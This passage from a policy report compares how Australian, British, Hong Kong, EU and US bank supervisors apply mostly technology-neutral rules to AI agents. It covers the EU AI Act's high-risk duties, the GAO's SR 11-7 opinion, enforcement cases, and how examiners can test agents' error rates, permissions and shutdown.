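| ECB | EU banking law and DORA | Questions to individual banks |
| Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) | General principles on AI from 2019 | A 2024 circular on generative AI |
| MAS | Guidelines on all AI, effective October 2027 | A consultation on agents, planned for 2027 |

When APRA released its letter, it said it was "not proposing to introduce additional requirements at this stage", but in the letter it criticised firms for treating AI risk as "just another technology". The two statements can be consistent, because a standard can stay the same while the work needed to meet it changes. CPS 230 requires a bank to test its controls, and testing an agent takes more work than testing a script. Still, Nixon and colleagues have a point when they write that the letter's language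 is technology-agnostic but "the substance is anything but". APRA gets much of the effect of a rule for agents without the consultation that a new standard would need. CPS 230 took almost three years to go from consultation to taking effect.

British regulators have held to neutrality for longer. When they asked firms about AI in 2022, respondents broadly said that existing rules did not prevent them from using it safely, according to TLT's *The Bank of England and PRA set out plans for safe AI*. TLT also describes SS1/23 as technology-agnostic but designed to capture factors relevant to AI models. The PRA has made AI a supervisory priority for 2026, and JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* lists a report covering agents among the year's planned work.

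The FCA's position is less clear. It told Parliament's Treasury Committee in 2025 that its approach remained technology-neutral, according to BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services*. Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review* notes that the FCA's own Mills Review did not recommend a separate AI regime either. But in the same month, PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reported that the regulator was calling for tougher rules. The most likely explanation is that the FCA is content with its rules for banks but worried about companies those rules do not cover. A&O Shearman reports that the FCA will review its "perimeter", the boundary between activities that need its authorisation and those that do not, while leaving the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers regime unchanged.

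Even a technology-neutral rule binds only the firms inside the regulatory perimeter. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA warned that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). A company whose agent moves customers' money or advises them on investments may need it. Parliament sets the perimeter, so the FCA cannot extend it on its own.

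The FCA expects banks to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates, and which controls they need in real time and under stress. It has also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by a customer's agent. It plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and technology providers, so these expectations may soon change.

In a 2024 circular, Hong Kong's HKMA told banks to keep a human in the loop in the early stage of using generative AI with customers. The circular set no end date for that stage. The alert agent asks customers for invoices, so a cautious bank might have an employee approve the agent's messages for the first few months, then ask the HKMA whether it could stop the approvals.

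### What the EU AI Act requires of banks

The AI Act applies only to AI, so it is not technology-neutral, but it has no separate category for agents. Its strictest requirements apply to uses it classifies as high-risk. For banks, the main high-risk use is assessing whether a person is creditworthy, but recruiting and evaluating employees also count.

Suppose the bank builds an agent to assess loan applicants. As the agent's "provider", the bank must manage the agent's risks throughout its life, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, make it keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. As the "deployer", or user, the bank must assign competent people to oversee the agent, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses AI. Before first using the agent, the bank must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. A rejected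 applicant can ask the bank to explain the AI's role in the decision.

A bank that buys the loan agent normally has only the deployer's duties. But if the bank buys a customer service agent and uses it to assess borrowers, the bank changes the system's purpose and takes on the provider's duties too. A manager could make this change by adding a few lines to the agent's instructions, perhaps without realising that they had any legal effect.

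The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments that the EU agreed that year delay them until December 2, 2027 for credit assessment. That is more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the law. Some other parts of the law already apply, including a duty to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot.

Banks that comply with EU banking rules on internal governance will be treated as meeting some of the Act's duties, and financial supervisors will generally enforce the Act against banks. In November 2025, the European Banking Authority compared the Act with banking and payments law and found no significant contradictions. Because the Act classifies systems by purpose, an agent that only recommends whether to approve a $2,000 loan will have to meet all the high-risk duties, while the alert agent will probably have to meet none of them.

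### The complaint that banks cannot know the standard

Some critics of the American approach do not want SR 11-7 back. American Banker's article on the unanswered questions in SR 26-2 accepts that the old framework did not suit language models and that removing it was sensible. It objects that the agencies put nothing in its place, while examiners can still ask a bank how it tests its agents and who challenges the results.

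Suppose a bank tests the alert agent on 3,000 alerts and finds no wrongful releases. The work takes about 500 hours and gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. One examiner might accept that, while another might want the same confidence for 1 in 10,000, which takes ten times as much work. The bank finds out which standard its examiner applies only after it has chosen its test. A cautious bank may therefore do far more testing than necessary or give up on a useful agent, while a less cautious one may test only 300 alerts and risk the examiner finding that inadequate.

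Vague standards are common in law, but courts make them clearer by publishing their decisions. Bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential, so one bank cannot learn from what examiners told another. A phrase like "unsafe or unsound" can therefore stay vague for years, even if examiners often apply it to agents.

### Was SR 11-7 really a rule?

Critics also doubt that "non-binding" means much in practice. American Banker cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that SR 11-7 was a rule and carried "full supervisory expectation regardless of its label". The GAO did find that SR 11-7 was a rule, but the quoted phrase goes further than its finding.

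GAO's *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), written in response to a question from Senator Thom Tillis, concluded that SR 11-7 is a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can then vote to overturn them. It defines a rule broadly, as an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. The Federal Reserve objected that its letters are not binding, but the GAO replied that Congress had meant the law to cover guidance too.

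So the decision did not make SR 11-7 enforceable against banks. Its practical effect was that Congress could have used the law's procedures to overturn SR 11-7. Congress treats such an opinion as if the agency had submitted the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act*.

The GAO's reasoning does support the critics on one point, which is that guidance can change what banks do even when it isn't binding. The law exempts agency procedures that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of anyone outside the agency. The GAO refused SR 11-7 this exemption because the guidance could lead banks to change their internal operations, which it considered a substantial effect.

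The GAO could reasonably decide either way on whether the OCC's November framework is a rule. The OCC addressed it to its own examiners, and the law also exempts rules about an agency's management or personnel. On the day it decided on SR 11-7, the GAO found that a different Federal Reserve letter, on how the central bank organised its supervision of the largest banks, was not a rule. The OCC's framework resembles that letter in form, but if banks rewrite their agents' controls to match it, its effect will be closer to that of SR 11-7.

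British firms have a similar worry. TheCityUK, an industry body, reported in its submission to the Mills Review, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, that some members wanted non-binding examples of how existing rules apply to AI. Others insisted that any clarification must not "harden into de facto prescriptive rules". Both groups may be right, because a bank that copies a regulator's example can defend itself easily. Most banks will therefore copy it, and the few with a better method will have to explain why they did something else.

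### Two replies to the critics

Defenders of the current approach reply that early rules can entrench bad practice. If regulators had required a person to approve every output of generative AI in 2023, when most of it was chatbot text, the rule would have seemed prudent. A bank with the alert agent would now need 125 reviewers to comply, and the experiments on automation bias suggest they would still miss many errors. The rule would also be hard to remove, because banks would have built departments around it and vendors would be selling software to satisfy it.

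This argument is stronger against prescribing a method than against publishing examples of acceptable evidence, which an agency can withdraw as quickly as the American agencies withdrew SR 11-7. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, takes the second approach by collecting good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes it as a way to help firms apply the existing framework. APRA's letter is less useful as a source of examples because it describes firms' weaknesses in more detail than practices good enough to copy.

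Defenders also point out that supervisors keep their general powers. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI operates safely. An American supervisor can order a bank to stop an unsafe or unsound practice even if no rule mentions agents. But recent OCC and FDIC limits on formal criticism make those powers weakest for an agent that has not yet lost money or whose harm falls mostly on customers.

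Critics of technology-neutral rules seem right that the rules make it hard for banks to predict what examiners will accept, though defenders also seem right that supervisors should not tell banks how to build their agents. A supervisor could address both concerns by regularly publishing anonymous summaries of the tests its examiners accepted and rejected, with the reasons. Banks could then use the summaries as something like case law.

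### Enforcement under rules that do not mention AI

A regulator using technology-neutral rules can punish a bank for an AI agent's failure without bringing a charge that mentions AI. The charge might be weak controls, late reports or misleading customers, and the agent might appear only in the facts of the case. Many supervisory measures are also confidential. It is therefore hard to tell how often supervisors have acted over agents, and searching penalty notices for the word "agent" would not give a reliable count.

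A case about software much simpler than an agent shows how such a charge could work. Hello Digit, an American financial technology company, offered an app whose algorithm decided when to move money from a customer's checking account into savings, and then moved it. The company promised that the tool would not cause overdrafts. It did, and in 2022 the CFPB fined the company $2.7 million for deceiving customers. Like an agent, the algorithm moved money without a person approving each transfer.

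The CFPB's case depended on what Hello Digit had promised customers. If the company had warned them that the tool sometimes caused overdrafts, it might not have broken any rule against deception, even with the same software. A bank could similarly reduce its risk of a deception claim by promising less about its agents, without improving them.

A 2025 Massachusetts case dealt more directly with the quality of the system itself. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest, a student lender, had failed to test its AI underwriting models for unfair effects on minority applicants. The attorney general relied on consumer protection and fair lending laws that do not mention AI, and the settlement required Earnest to pay $2.5 million and to govern and test its models. Existing laws can therefore govern how a company manages and tests its AI models, at least where those laws prohibit a specific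 harm such as discrimination. It is less clear what they would add for the alert agent, which typically fails by being slightly wrong too often.

### What supervisors can verify

Any of these rules works only if a supervisor can tell whether a bank is following it. Examiners traditionally pull a sample of files and read them. Suppose an examiner reads 100 of the payments the alert agent released and finds nothing wrong. The true rate of wrongful releases could still be as high as about 3%, since

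0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If the agent releases 18,000 payments a day and 3% of them are wrongful, that is 540 wrongful releases a day. A sample of 100 with no errors gives reasonable assurance about a loan officer who approves ten loans a week, but very little about this agent.

Permissions are much easier to verify. The examiner can check which tools the agent's login can use, then watch staff try to release a payment of $10,001 in a test system. A shutdown drill takes an afternoon and gives a clear pass or fail. The agent's written reasons are the hardest to verify. A supervisor with limited time should probably check permissions and shutdown directly, and rely on the bank's own tests for error rates after checking how the bank ran them.

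Supervisors could also compare banks directly by having each one run its agent, in a simulation, on the same secret set of 30,000 invented alerts. Adapting the alerts to each bank's tools and data would take a lot of work, and the test would lose its value as soon as anybody leaked the alerts to a vendor.

For now, supervisors are mostly asking banks questions. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported on October 13 that three top American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about advanced AI, including whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because they feared that AI could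 cause serious disruption sooner than they had expected.

The report relies on unnamed sources, but its account fits what the authorities have said publicly. A bank can use a good inventory to answer the questions about Chinese technology and cyber defence, but not the question of whether it can control an autonomous system. A written assurance that it can is weak evidence unless the examiner also sees a drill.

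### Supervisors' skills and their own agents

APRA found that many banks' auditors lacked the skills to assess agents, and supervisors have to recruit from the same small pool of people, usually at lower pay. There is little public information about supervisors' own skills. Tandem's *What are the regulators saying about artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that the council that coordinates American bank examiners has reported giving them several training opportunities on AI. This doesn't show how many examiners could design a test for an agent or spot a flaw in a bank's test.

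Some supervisors hope to make up the shortage with AI. The FCA oversees the conduct of about 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise some 60,000 more businesses for anti-money-laundering compliance, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in June that it was exploring using agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it handles a billion rows of data a day. By October it planned to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervision and intervenes faster (Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*). Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* expects this to make supervision feel very different to firms, even without new rules.

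An agent that reads every firm's data could find problems that a yearly visit would miss, but it would also make mistakes on the same scale as banks' agents. If the FCA's software checked all 95,500 firms monthly and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would produce 955 false alarms a month. Dismissing them at two hours each would take about 1,900 hours, the full-time work of twelve people. Supervisors under pressure might start approving the agent's findings without reading them, as banks' reviewers do.

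Like a bank's own AI monitor, the FCA's agent might share weaknesses with the agents it checks. The FCA could lower that risk by comparing banks' records with customer complaints and police reports.
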